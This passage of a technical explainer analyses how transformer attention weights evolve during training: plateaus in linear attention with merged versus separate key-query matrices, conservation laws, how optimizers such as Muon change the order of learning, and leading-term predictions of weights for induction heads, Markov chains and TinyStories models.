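With D = 4, a merged head has a 5-by-5 value matrix and a 5-by-5 key-query matrix, or 50 weights in total. Only the bottom row of the value matrix contributes to the prediction, which is a single number. The last column of the key-query matrix has no effect because it multiplies the zero below x_q. That leaves 25 weights that affect the prediction. The other 25 have no gradient for any prompt, just as the label-recall blocks that read the query's missing position vector have none.

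Of the 25 weights that matter, eight can stay at zero. They form a vector r in the value matrix and a vector s in the key-query matrix. If both are zero, the prediction is

```
ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀUᵢ x_q        with β = (y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)/N
```

where the sum runs over the heads, vᵢ is one value weight and Uᵢ is a D-by-D block of the key-query matrix. This is enough to solve the task. In a long prompt β is close to Λw, so a head with v = 1 and U = Λ⁻¹ returns w·x_q.

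Reversing the sign of w also reverses the signs of all labels, β, the prediction and its error. But r alone would add a term that doesn't contain the labels, and s alone would add a term that contains only their squares, so neither term changes sign. The gradients for r and s from the two prompts therefore cancel. Since w and −w are equally likely, the population gradients for r and s are zero, and both parameters stay at zero.

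This makes r = s = 0 an invariant subspace, but training doesn't necessarily move towards it. If r and s are both slightly non-zero, they add the term (r·β)(s·x_q), which changes sign when the correct answer does. When the weights are near zero, r and s then reinforce each other and grow at a rate equal to the square of the largest eigenvalue of Λ. With eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that rate is 0.16, compared with 0.19 for v and U. The growth stops once the model has learned the task, but the simple formula for ŷ requires initializing r and s to exactly zero.

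The cancellation also depends on the rules being symmetric. Zhang and colleagues broke it by giving some of the training prompts the same w. The r term then lets the model apply a memorized rule without using the labels, much as δ stores associations in the block-list model. The larger the share of prompts with this fixed rule, the lower the training loss right after the first drop.

### Merged matrices: one drop

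With merged matrices, the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of the entries of β and x_q. The value weights form one layer and the blocks Uᵢ the other. The gradient of v is proportional to U and the gradient of U is proportional to v, so both grow exponentially from a small start. If they start at size ε, the loss stays flat for a time of about

ln(1/ε) / ‖Λ²‖,

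where ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ². It then drops once. Apart from zero, training can only come to rest at a global minimum.

When all directions have variance one, Zhang and colleagues solve the whole course of training. Starting from very small weights, every Uᵢ becomes a multiple of the identity, and the prediction is σβ·x_q. In suitable units of time, σ obeys

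```
dσ/dt = 2√D σ(1 − aσ)        with a = 1 + (D + 1)/N.
```

This is logistic growth, which starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at 1/a. The heads stay in fixed proportion as they grow. With eight heads and D = 4, the 136 weights that can move therefore move together along one straight line, although the random start determines how much each head contributes.

When the variances differ, each Uᵢ changes direction during training. Early on, it points along Λ², which is much larger along the directions with the most variance. For variances of 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio is 16 to 1. By the end, Uᵢ has to be close to a multiple of Λ⁻¹, which is larger along the directions with less variance. For the same two variances, in prompts of 31 examples with a total variance of one, the final ratio is about 1 to 3.3. If a block starts at zero, its off-diagonal entries stay at zero in eigenvector coordinates,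 so it moves within D directions, one per eigenvector.

### Separate matrices: one eigenvector at a time

In the simplest separate version, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and the prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ (β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q).

D such heads can compute everything the merged model can. But a head is now a product of three trainable factors, so near zero the gradient of each is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have size v, and k and q point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the head obeys

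```
dv/dt ≈ λ²v²,
```

until it approaches its final size. This makes the initial plateau much longer. With the eigenvalues above and a starting size of 0.01, the formulas give about 25 units of time with merged matrices and 625 with separate ones.

| What a head trains | Growth near zero | Length of the first plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Key-query matrix only | constant | no plateau |
| Value weight and merged matrix | proportional to size | proportional to ln(1/ε) |
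| Value weight, key and query | proportional to size squared | proportional to 1/ε |

The top row applies to *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which merges the key and query matrices and fixes the value matrix at the identity. The prediction is then linear in the weights, so zero is not a saddle. Each of these two choices removes a possible cause of a plateau.

The squared growth also explains why the heads grow one at a time. Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the first takes off, at λ²t = 100, the other has reached only 0.09. With exponential growth they would have kept their ratio of 10 to 9 and grown together, as merged heads do.

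The growth rate is highest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the first head aligns with it. Once this head has grown, the remaining error no longer contains that direction. The next head then grows fastest along the second eigenvector, and so on. For the four eigenvalues above and 31 examples per prompt, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives these plateaus:

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss | Time to learn the next one, relative to the first |
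|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | – |

The predicted drop times are based on the assumption that each head starts growing from the same small size. That size actually depends on the random start and on earlier training, so the timing of the later drops varies more from run to run. The plateaus in six simulated runs matched the predicted losses well. If we stop training on a plateau, the model performs linear regression using only the directions it has learned so far, a method known as principal component regression.

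Training could in principle stop at 2ᴰ solutions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors. From a small initialization, it visits only D + 1 of them, in order of eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 2ᴰ solutions exist, but they support the claim about the order with an approximation, which assumes that the active head is exactly aligned and the other heads do not change, and with close agreement with simulations.

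In that approximation, each head moves along one direction, in which v grows together with the parts of k and q that lie along the head's eigenvector. Four heads with nine weights each would then cover four dimensions, one after another. These directions vary between runs, unlike the 19 directions in label recall. Four eigenvectors can be assigned to four heads in 24 ways, each with its own subspace, and the random starting weights determine which assignment occurs.

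Real heads have more than one key and query vector, and all R pairs in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, the other pairs quickly move away from zero. With D = 8, the loss has clear plateaus after the model has learned 0, 2, 4 and 6 eigenvectors for R = 2, and after 0 and 4 for R = 4. A single head with R = D has one long plateau, so its loss curve looks much more like that of the merged model.

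*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate key and query matrices on in-context regression and finds similar training dynamics. The apparent conflict with other results may arise because its model has a single head and no value weights, which removes the competition between heads. Separate matrices still generalized better when training data were scarce, though both versions ended up with a similar diagonal structure when data were plentiful.

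Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with the softmax restored. The loss again dropped once in the merged model and several times in the separate model, although the phases between drops were less flat. In linear attention, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and at the largest scale the loss fell smoothly from the start. The one-by-one order therefore depends on small initialization as well as separate matrices.

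### The scalar case

Merged and separate weights train differently even when Q and K are single numbers. Suppose the model needs w = 1 and the loss is (1 − w)²/2. If we train w directly, gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1 − w, so w starts growing from zero immediately and reaches 1/2 after 0.69 units of time.

Now let w = qk and train q and k. The equations become

```
dq/dt = k(1 − qk)
dk/dt = q(1 − qk).
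```

If both factors start at zero, neither ever changes, as with full matrices. When w = 0, the merged model computes the same output, but its gradient is 1.

Multiplying the first equation by 2q and the second by 2k gives the same right-hand side, so q² and k² change at the same rate. Gradient flow therefore conserves c = q² − k², which controls how fast w learns:

dw/dt = (q² + k²)(1 − w) = √(c² + 4w²) (1 − w).

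When c is zero, w barely changes near w = 0. When c is large, the square root is nearly constant, and w approaches its target exponentially, as in the merged model.

| Start | q² − k² | Time until w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, w = 0 | – | 0.69 |
| q = k = 0 | 0 | never |
| q = k = 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 |
| q = 0.1, k = 0 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| q = 1, k = 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Three of the separate starts have w = 0, so the model initially behaves the same way in all three, yet one never learns and another learns faster than the merged model. To predict the path of w, we need to know both its value and how it is split between q and k.

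A bad split between q and k can stop learning even when neither weight is zero. If q = 0.01 and k = −0.01, both shrink towards zero, because gradient updates raise their negative product and neither weight can cross zero. Heads with a trainable value weight avoid this more easily. If v is negative, q and k can grow with opposite signs and the product of all three weights still has the right sign.

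### What an attention layer conserves

The same calculation works for whole matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product QᵀK. Gradient flow then gives

```
dQ/dt = −K Gᵀ
dK/dt = −Q G,
```

and both QQᵀ and KKᵀ change at the rate −(KGᵀQᵀ + QGKᵀ). Their difference QQᵀ − KKᵀ stays constant. The value and output matrices also enter the model only as a product, so VVᵀ − OOᵀ is constant too, if we write O in the same shape as V.

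The data affect these equations only through G, and the argument works for any G. The laws therefore require neither symmetry in the data nor averaging over the data distribution, and would hold even for gradient flow on a single unusual sentence.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, for one softmax head, every quantity conserved on all datasets is locally a function of these two matrices, provided Q and K together have full rank and V and O together do too. They also showed that each head in a multi-head layer has its own pair of conserved matrices, but left open whether there were more conservation laws. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that there are none.

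Less is known about deeper transformers. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in models that alternate single-head attention layers with MLPs and have no normalization layers, the laws involving only one layer's weights are the same as for that layer in isolation. The proof doesn't rule out laws that combine weights from several layers, but a numerical search in a network with two residual blocks found none, except when the input was a single number.

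Tran and colleagues show that sinusoidal position vectors leave the laws unchanged, but rotary encoding, which many current language models use, leads to different laws. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the scores no longer depend on Q and K only through QᵀK.

Finite training steps break the laws slightly. In the scalar case we can calculate the error exactly. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w and η the learning rate, one step turns q² − k² into

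(1 − η²g²)(q² − k²).

The change is proportional to η², while the weights move in proportion to η. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, with a constant learning rate and bounded gradients, the expected error after n steps of SGD is at most proportional to nη². Halving the learning rate cuts this bound to a quarter for the same number of steps, or to half if we train for twice as many steps to cover the same distance.

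To test this, Marcotte and colleagues trained a transformer with SGD to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and tracked the query and key matrices of one head in the first layer. The error grew with η², as predicted. Masking, which stops positions from attending to later ones, made no difference. In 2026, Tran and colleagues ran further tests with full-batch training and SGD, on small and large datasets with several types of data. Their results also supported the predicted laws.

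Weight decay makes the conserved matrices shrink exponentially at a known rate. Adam disrupts the conservation laws more. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and a numerical search found no conservation laws for attention layers. For a product of two factors, the exception is the scalar case, where |q| − |k| is constant.

### A curved surface of high dimension

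Conservation laws restrict training much less than the theorem on label recall does. An attention head with 64 rows in each matrix and a residual stream of 768 numbers has 196,608 weights. Each of the two conserved matrices is symmetric and 64 by 64, so it contains 2,080 independent numbers, and together they give 4,160 laws. These laws leave a surface with 192,448 dimensions, about 98% of the number of weights.

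The surface is also curved. In the scalar case with q² − k² = 1, the weights move along a hyperbola. One number specifies their position on the curve, but their displacements from the start span both dimensions of the plane, so principal component analysis would find two dimensions. A path inside a one-dimensional subspace would be straight.

When q² − k² = 0, the hyperbola becomes the two straight lines q = k and q = −k. Small starting weights put a scalar model close to this case. In the narrow heads of linear attention, gradient flow conserves |k|² − |q|² and |k|² − v², so small starting weights keep the lengths of v, k and q nearly equal. These conservation laws don't constrain the directions of k and q, which align with an eigenvector because growth is fastest in that direction.

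A conservation law that is linear in the weights can restrict them to a flat subspace. Marcotte and colleagues find an example in the output layer of a classifier with softmax and cross-entropy loss. Raising all the output scores by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so for each input coordinate, the sum of its weights over all classes stays constant during training. With 50,000 possible tokens and 768 coordinates, this gives 768 laws for 38.4 million weights, so the flat subspace has almost as many dimensions as the full weight space.

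In label recall, symmetry keeps the weights in a 19-dimensional subspace, and within the three-coefficient model a conservation law also confines α and β to a curve. Only the symmetry argument explains why so many weights are not needed to describe the path.

### Optimizers that change the order

All the results on the order of learning so far assume gradient descent. Muon, an optimizer that developers of large language models have started to use, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the matrix of accumulated gradients and changes it so that all its non-zero singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are approximately one. Spectral gradient descent is an idealized version that does this exactly and has no momentum. For example,

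```
[ 0.16   0   ]                 [ 1  0 ]
[  0    0.01 ]     becomes     [ 0  1 ]
```

Gradient descent would move 16 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Spectral gradient descent moves equally far in both.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) applies spectral gradient flow to the linear attention model with separate keys and queries. The heads learn one at a time under gradient flow but all at once under spectral gradient flow. In a simulation with two eigenvectors, both components of the combined key-query product started growing together under spectral gradient flow, and the long plateaus disappeared. The architecture, task and loss were the same for both optimizers, so the one-by-one order depends on the optimizer as well as the model.

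In the scalar model, this normalization reduces each gradient to its sign, so q and k both grow at speed one. Starting from q = k = ε, they reach 1 after a time of 1 − ε, so the plateau disappears however small ε is. At exactly zero there is still no gradient to normalize, and the model remains stuck.

Changing the optimizer can reverse the order in which a network learns components. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, so it learns strong components first. Under spectral gradient descent, each of the two factors grows at constant speed, so their product reaches s in time proportional to √s and weak components finish first.

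Learning everything at once hurts generalization in some tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network also got the unseen combinations right, and its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, the true dimension of the task. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the training data equally well but failed on the unseen combinations, and the hidden layer had a higher effective rank. A two-layer softmax transformer trained with Muon similarly failed to extrapolate.

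Sharpness-aware minimization, which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, has a milder effect. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed it in the same attention model. Under their approximation, training has the same resting points as with gradient descent, but the early growth of a head becomes

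```
dv/dt ≈ λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λ²v,
```

where ρ is the distance to the nearby point. They show that the learning times of the eigenvectors become more even, and in 25 simulated runs the drops were also more evenly spaced. The equation suggests that the effect is limited for small starting weights. Since λ² multiplies both terms, most of the difference in speed between strong and weak eigenvectors remains. The approximation also breaks down when v is not well above ρ, because it then predicts that the head shrinks.

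### Softmax attention with one relevant token

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, and exact results with softmax usually need a simpler task. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies single-location regression, in which only one token in the sequence determines the answer. A hidden direction k* marks the relevant token, and the answer is proportional to that token's dot product with a second hidden direction, v*. In one version, the relevant token is shifted along k*. In another, tokens with a larger dot product with k* are more likely to be the relevant one.

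The model has two trainable vectors, k and v. It scores each token by its product with k, turns the scores into attention weights and averages the tokens' products with v using those weights. There is no query vector, because the model has to pick out the same kind of token in every sequence. The best solution has v = v* and k proportional to k*. With softmax attention, this solution reaches the lowest error any predictor could achieve, which linear attention can't do.

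Seven numbers determine the population loss, however long the vectors are:

| Summary quantity | During training |
|---|---|
| k·k* and v·v* | can change |
| k·k and v·v | can change |
| k·v*, v·k* and k·v | stay at zero |

The last three, k·v*, v·k* and k·v, stay at zero if they start there and k* and v* are at right angles. Reversing both v and v* flips the sign of the prediction and the answer, so the loss stays the same. But it also flips the sign of all three products, so the loss has no slope along any of them when all three are zero. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this is a good approximation for an ordinary random start.

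When the last three of these seven numbers are zero, the gradient for k is a combination of k* and k, so k stays in the plane spanned by k* and its starting value. The same is true of v and v*. The training path therefore spans at most four dimensions, however many dimensions the tokens have. The seven numbers are not themselves weight directions, because k·k and v·v are quadratic in the weights.

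The softmax also removes the saddle at zero. When k = v = 0, it weights every token equally, so the average still includes the relevant token and v has a nonzero gradient, as γ does in label recall. Linear attention with the same two vectors has zero gradient at that point because its output depends on the product of k and v, and both are zero. Duranthon and colleagues therefore add a constant to the linear attention weights to break the symmetry.

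For in-context regression with softmax, the evidence is mostly experimental. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports training a four-head softmax layer with Adam on prompts of 40 noisy examples in five dimensions. For each head, the plots show the average diagonal entry of the key-query matrix and the last entry of the output-value vector. The pattern in the weights appeared early and persisted through 500,000 steps. The two plotted quantities correspond to U and v in linear attention, where equal variances also make U a multiple of the identity.

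Theorists still merge the key and query matrices when they study softmax attention. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) does so while citing Zhang and colleagues' finding that separate matrices can follow markedly different paths from merged ones. For the 19 and 28 directions, the proofs therefore describe how the product QᵀK would move if it were a free matrix. When Q and K are separate, the speed and direction of its movement also depend on QQᵀ and KKᵀ.

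## Markov chains and short stories: predicting the weights from the first gradient steps

The proofs for label recall and block lists use a symmetry of the data to find which directions in the weights change. Ordinary text lacks such a symmetry, but another method works without it, by calculating the gradient at the start of training and keeping only the largest terms. If the weights start at or near zero, the model gives every token the same probability and every position the same attention, so the gradient has a simple formula. The largest part of a matrix's change is called its leading term. In a language model, this term is a table of word statistics.

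This result is weaker than confinement by symmetry because movement in other directions is small rather than zero, and stays small only while the weights remain close to their initial values.

### An induction head in three steps

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a two-layer transformer. They generated text one character at a time from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, except after certain trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same character, but that character changed from sequence to sequence. The model could memorize the ordinary letter pairs but needed an induction head to predict the character after a trigger.

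To make the analysis possible, they froze all embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at random values. They also set the query matrices to the identity, so that each key matrix acted as a merged key-query matrix. The induction head then depended on three trainable matrices: the key matrices of both layers and the output matrix of the second layer. These correspond to α, β and γ in label recall.

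The theorem says that three gradient steps are enough to build the head if each step changes only one matrix, starting from the top. At first, attention is uniform and the second layer passes on an average of all the characters so far. When the correct answer is the successor of a trigger that has appeared before, this average is certain to contain that answer. The gradient for the output matrix picks this up, because it is a sum over possible answers k of

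p(k) · w_k (μ̂_k − μ_k)ᵀ,

where p(k) is the frequency of k, w_k its output embedding and μ_k the average input to the matrix when k is correct. If all answers are equally common, μ̂_k is simply the average input over all cases. A step against the gradient therefore links k to whatever is more common than usual when k is the answer. Anything that appears equally often for every answer cancels. Once the output matrix copies characters correctly, the second layer's key matrix gets a gradient towards positions that follow an earlier trigger. The first layer's key matrix then learns to attend to the previous position.

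The proof assumes infinite data and nearly orthogonal embeddings, but the schedule departs further from practice. In ordinary training, all three matrices change at every step, and each change alters the gradients of the other two. The theorem shows that the gradients contain enough information to build the circuit in this order, but it doesn't show that ordinary training builds it this way.

Experiments support this order of learning. Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations and found that the key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its links, which it did even when trained alone. Muşat and colleagues later proved the same order for three coefficients trained together, with γ first, then β, then α, though in a much simpler model.

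### Markov chains and mutual information

Nichani and colleagues trained the layers in the opposite order. In their simplest case, each sequence comes from a new Markov chain, and the model has to estimate from the prompt which token is likely to come next. Their reduced model has two trainable blocks. They first trained the block in the first layer, which compares positions, and then the block in the second layer, which compares tokens.

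This works because the reduced model starts with part of the solution built in. Its fixed output layer copies whatever the second layer retrieves, and its second-layer block starts at β₀I, a weak version of the pattern the task requires. The first-layer gradient is proportional to β₀, so the first stage would change nothing if the second-layer block started at zero.

The first-layer gradient has a simple interpretation. For position i and an earlier position j, its main part is

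g = E[ Σ π(s′|s) / μ(s′) · P(token j is s and token i is s′) ] − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens s and s′, π(s′|s) is the chain's probability of moving from s to s′, μ(s′) is the long-run frequency of s′, and E averages over chains. When j comes immediately before i, g equals the χ²-mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Tokens further back reveal less, because their influence has to pass through the tokens in between. The gradient is therefore largest at the previous position.

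We can check this with two-state chains. Suppose half of them stay in the same state with probability 0.9, and the other half switch with probability 0.9. The formula then gives:

| Steps back from position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.26 |

The zeros occur because the two kinds of chain contribute equal and opposite amounts. Attention to the previous position grows faster than attention to any other position, and the softmax then amplifies the difference.

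The theorem also covers other patterns of dependence, such as lists in which every second token depends only on the one before it. In each case, first-layer attention comes to match the true pattern. But the proof leaves open how the second layer and the output layer would acquire their starting patterns, and whether the first layer would still learn to attend to the right positions if everything were trained together.

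### The order in which layers can learn

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) starts all the trainable matrices at zero, including a linear feed-forward layer. The task is a noisy version of trigger recall. Within each sequence, a fixed trigger has one correct successor, but a generic token, the same in every sequence, sometimes replaces that successor. Like "the" after "in", the generic token is often a safe guess but carries no information about the context.

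On the first step, the key-query matrix has no gradient. The feed-forward and value matrices both start to predict the generic token, but at equal learning rates the feed-forward layer's signal is about N times as strong, where N is the vocabulary size. The value matrix must extract the same signal from an average over the whole context, so it also needs about N times as many examples to do so reliably. On a later step, the key-query matrix learns to attend to positions just after a trigger and, more weakly, to prefer the correct successor over the generic token.

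The model has only one attention layer because each position receives a copy of the previous token in advance. The result on the key-query matrix also assumes infinite data and a feed-forward layer that has already learned the generic token. Chen and colleagues found the same division of labour in an ordinary two-layer transformer, trained on data where the generic token appeared half the time. When they removed the second feed-forward layer after training, the model gave the correct successor a probability of about 0.98.

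*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) directly tests whether the order matters by training one attention head to detect a certain symbol in a word. The model has one attention score and one output weight per symbol, and it must learn which symbol to detect.

If all weights start at zero, the model outputs "no" for every word, so only words that contain the symbol produce an error. The symbol takes up a larger share of those words than any other symbol. With an alphabet of 50, the first step therefore raises the symbol's output weight about twice as much as the others, and this difference determines which symbol the attention scores will favour. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one output step, one attention step and further output training solve the task. They also prove that if attention starts uniform, then for any initial output weights,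 starting with a single attention step fails for at least one choice of symbol.

They compared several such plans with ordinary joint training on six tasks. These are the test accuracies on three of them:

| Training plan | Contains one symbol | Contains two symbols | In-context bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
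| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The order matters much less in the two-symbol task, which needs several heads. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some heads favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention gets a useful gradient immediately.

Even when the staged plan matches the final accuracy of joint training, the weights can change differently along the way. In joint training, the output weight of the target symbol can overshoot and then fall back while attention sharpens. Freezing the output layer during the attention step prevents this, so the staged analysis can't explain it.

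### Three layers trained on short stories

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyse an attention-only transformer of any moderate depth, training all layers together on natural text rather than in stages. The model keeps the ordinary residual stream. Each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every weight matrix has one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each layer has a merged key-query matrix, a value matrix that also serves as the output matrix, and one adjustable score for each distance between positions.

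The main test used a three-layer version of the model, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. This model has seven large matrices and about 63 million weights.

If everything starts at zero, the weights begin to move in three steps.

**Step 1: the output matrix.** The model predicts all words with equal probability, so the error is the actual next word minus a uniform guess. Averaged over the corpus, the change in the output matrix is proportional to a table B with entries

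B(i, j) = P(i) · [P(j follows i) − 1/3000].

This is a table of word pairs, weighted by how common the first word is. The value and key-query matrices have no gradient yet, for the same reason that the attention matrices have none in label recall.

**Step 2: the value matrices.** Attention is still uniform, so each layer averages the preceding text. The gradient combines this average with the next word and the new output matrix, which gives ΦᵀBᵀ. The table Φ records which words tend to appear anywhere in the text before a given word, compared with a uniform guess. For example, the entry of ΦᵀBᵀ for "pond" and "big" is large if the words that tend to appear some time after "pond" also come directly after "big".

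Step 3 concerns the key-query matrices. Given the first two matrices, attending to a word changes the prediction by an amount proportional to ΦᵀBᵀB. The table BᵀB measures how much two words tend to follow the same words. Words that do so are roughly interchangeable, as "he" and "she" often are. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the prediction for words that tend to appear after "pond" and for words that can replace them.

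At each position in the corpus, the key-query gradient measures how much more each earlier word would have helped to predict the actual next word than the average earlier word would have. This difference counts toward the pair formed by the current word and the earlier one. Averaging the differences over the corpus gives a table Q. The scores for distances are calculated the same way, except that each difference counts toward the distance between the two words instead of the pair.

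After many small steps, with τ for the number of steps times the learning rate, the leading terms are

```
output matrix        τ · B
value matrices       (τ²/2) · ΦᵀBᵀ
key-query matrices   (τ⁴/8) · Q
```

The output matrix has a constant gradient, so it grows like τ. The value gradient is proportional to the output matrix, so the value matrix grows like τ². The key-query gradient is proportional to the product of the output and value matrices, so the key-query matrix grows like τ⁴. At τ = 0.04, the three coefficients are 0.04, 0.0008 and 0.0000003. In label recall, γ, β and α also start out growing like the first, second and fourth powers of time.

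Every layer has the same leading terms, so at this level of approximation the model's weights move along only three directions. Unlike the identity patterns in label recall, these directions depend on the corpus, and we have to compute them from the text. An induction head requires its two layers to do different things, so the differences between them must come from the smaller terms that the formulas leave out.

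### How well the prediction fits

Im and colleagues compared the trained matrices with their leading terms by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices are multiples of each other. They trained with random batches at a learning rate of 0.005 and recorded the lowest similarity over all epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated the test with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces.

| Weights | 3,000 words, 100 epochs | 10,000 word pieces, 10 epochs |
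|---|---|---|
| Key-query | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess, to 5.35.

The fit is far better than the theorem guarantees. For this model, the theorem applies only while τ is below about 0.028, which covers five updates at the lower learning rate and none at the higher one. Training for 100 epochs on 65,536 stories in batches of 2,048 takes 3,200 updates. Even within those five updates, the bound on the error in the key-query matrices is more than 200 times the largest possible size of the leading term, so a matrix of zeros would also satisfy it. The derivation and the measurements therefore support the formulas much more than the error bounds do.

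One reason the fit is nearly perfect at the lower learning rate is that the model had not trained for long. After 100 epochs τ is about 16, which the run at the higher rate reaches in 10 epochs. If a word makes up 1% of the text and another word follows it a fifth of the time, then at τ = 16 the output matrix raises the second word's odds by only about 3%. The predictions are still close to uniform, as the derivation assumes.

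Two matrices can also have a high cosine and still differ in ways that matter. The cosine ignores a matrix's overall scale, so it doesn't test the growth rates τ, τ²/2 and τ⁴/8. A cosine of 0.9995 leaves 0.1% of the matrix's squared length in other directions, but 0.9 leaves 19% and 0.7 leaves 51%. Large entries also largely determine the cosine. For example, (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.98 even though four of the five entries differ. In the TinyStories model, the large entries belong mostly to common words, so the fit could be much worse for rare ones.

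Two random matrices of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so even 0.7 is far above chance. A comparison with a table built from word frequencies alone would be a harder test, and would show how much of the match depends on the relations between words.

To test whether the leading terms matter for predictions, Im and colleagues removed them one matrix at a time from the model trained with the higher learning rate.

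| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| Key-query matrix, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value matrix, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

The model's loss depends on the leading terms of the output and value matrices, but hardly at all on those of the key-query matrices. Im and colleagues attribute this to the slow growth of the key-query matrices. The useful part of attention may instead lie in directions that the leading term misses. Setting a whole key-query matrix to zero would help decide between these explanations. If the loss still barely changed, attention in that layer would not yet be contributing much.

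The tables contain recognizable relations between words. In B, "ball" and "truck" are among the 30 words most strongly linked to "red", and Φ links "fish" with "pond" and "lake". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the tables capture such relations.

Im and colleagues also looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with feed-forward layers and many attention heads. Its matrices have different dimensions from the theoretical ones, so the researchers compared covariance matrices, which record how similar the model's representations of different words are. Early in training these agreed closely with the theory in almost all layers, then drifted away, starting with the earlier layers. This test is looser than the one on TinyStories because rotating all of a model's word vectors leaves their similarities unchanged, so a match doesn't mean that the weights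 themselves follow the formulas.

### Freezing the blocks that barely move

Im and colleagues' theorem allows every matrix to change during training. More often, theorists first train a model, see which blocks changed, and then fix the others at zero for the proof, as Nichani and colleagues did.

In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a one-layer transformer to imitate a simpler model, the teacher. For each position, the teacher averages the inputs at K fixed positions, multiplies the result by a matrix V\*, and may then apply a simple non-linear function. Pooling layers in image models and some graph neural networks work this way.

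The transformer's input at each position has a content vector and a position vector, so the value matrix has two blocks and the merged key-query matrix has four. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained the full model to convergence and plotted all six blocks. Only the value block that reads content and the key-query block that compares positions with positions had clearly changed. The researchers fixed the other four at zero.

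In the reduced model, three coefficients describe all the weights. The first multiplies V\* in the value matrix, the second raises the attention scores of the correct positions, and the third lowers those of all other positions. Starting from zero, the model recovers the teacher, and its excess loss falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Experiments on four kinds of teacher agree with this rate. The experiments show that the two remaining blocks are enough to learn these tasks, but not that the full model learns them in the same way.

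For teachers without the non-linear function, we can partly check the frozen blocks by hand. Reversing the sign of every content vector also reverses the correct answer, so by the argument used for the vectors r and s in linear attention, the average gradient is zero for the value block that reads positions and for the two key-query blocks that mix content with position. As long as the model is in its reduced form, these three blocks would stay at zero even if they were trained.

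The same argument does not cover the block that compares content with content. For example, one teacher divides 36 positions into groups of four and returns each group's average, multiplied by a single vector of length one. On the second step, the content block's gradient is roughly a hundred times as large as the position block's. If a position attends more to similar content, the average it retrieves shifts towards its own content, which is part of the correct answer. Attending to the right positions works better in the long run, but at the start each position contributes only 1/36 of the average, so the position block gets a much weaker signal.

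A plot from the end of training could easily fail to show this. The content block might grow and then shrink, or stay the same size while the position block outgrows it. Freezing the content block would remove an early stage of learning and change how quickly the other two blocks develop, even if the final weights looked the same.

A block that changes little can still be necessary. In label recall, α barely changes early in training, but the induction head would never form if we froze α at zero. In the Markov-chain model, the second-layer block can start with an arbitrarily small β₀, but without this block the first layer gets no gradient.

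Some weights stay small because the training data provide no signal for training them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained their reduced model to imitate a pooling layer on images of handwritten digits. It learned the correct attention pattern except at patches along the edges of the image, which are almost always blank. The attention scores for those patches would matter on images with content at the edges.

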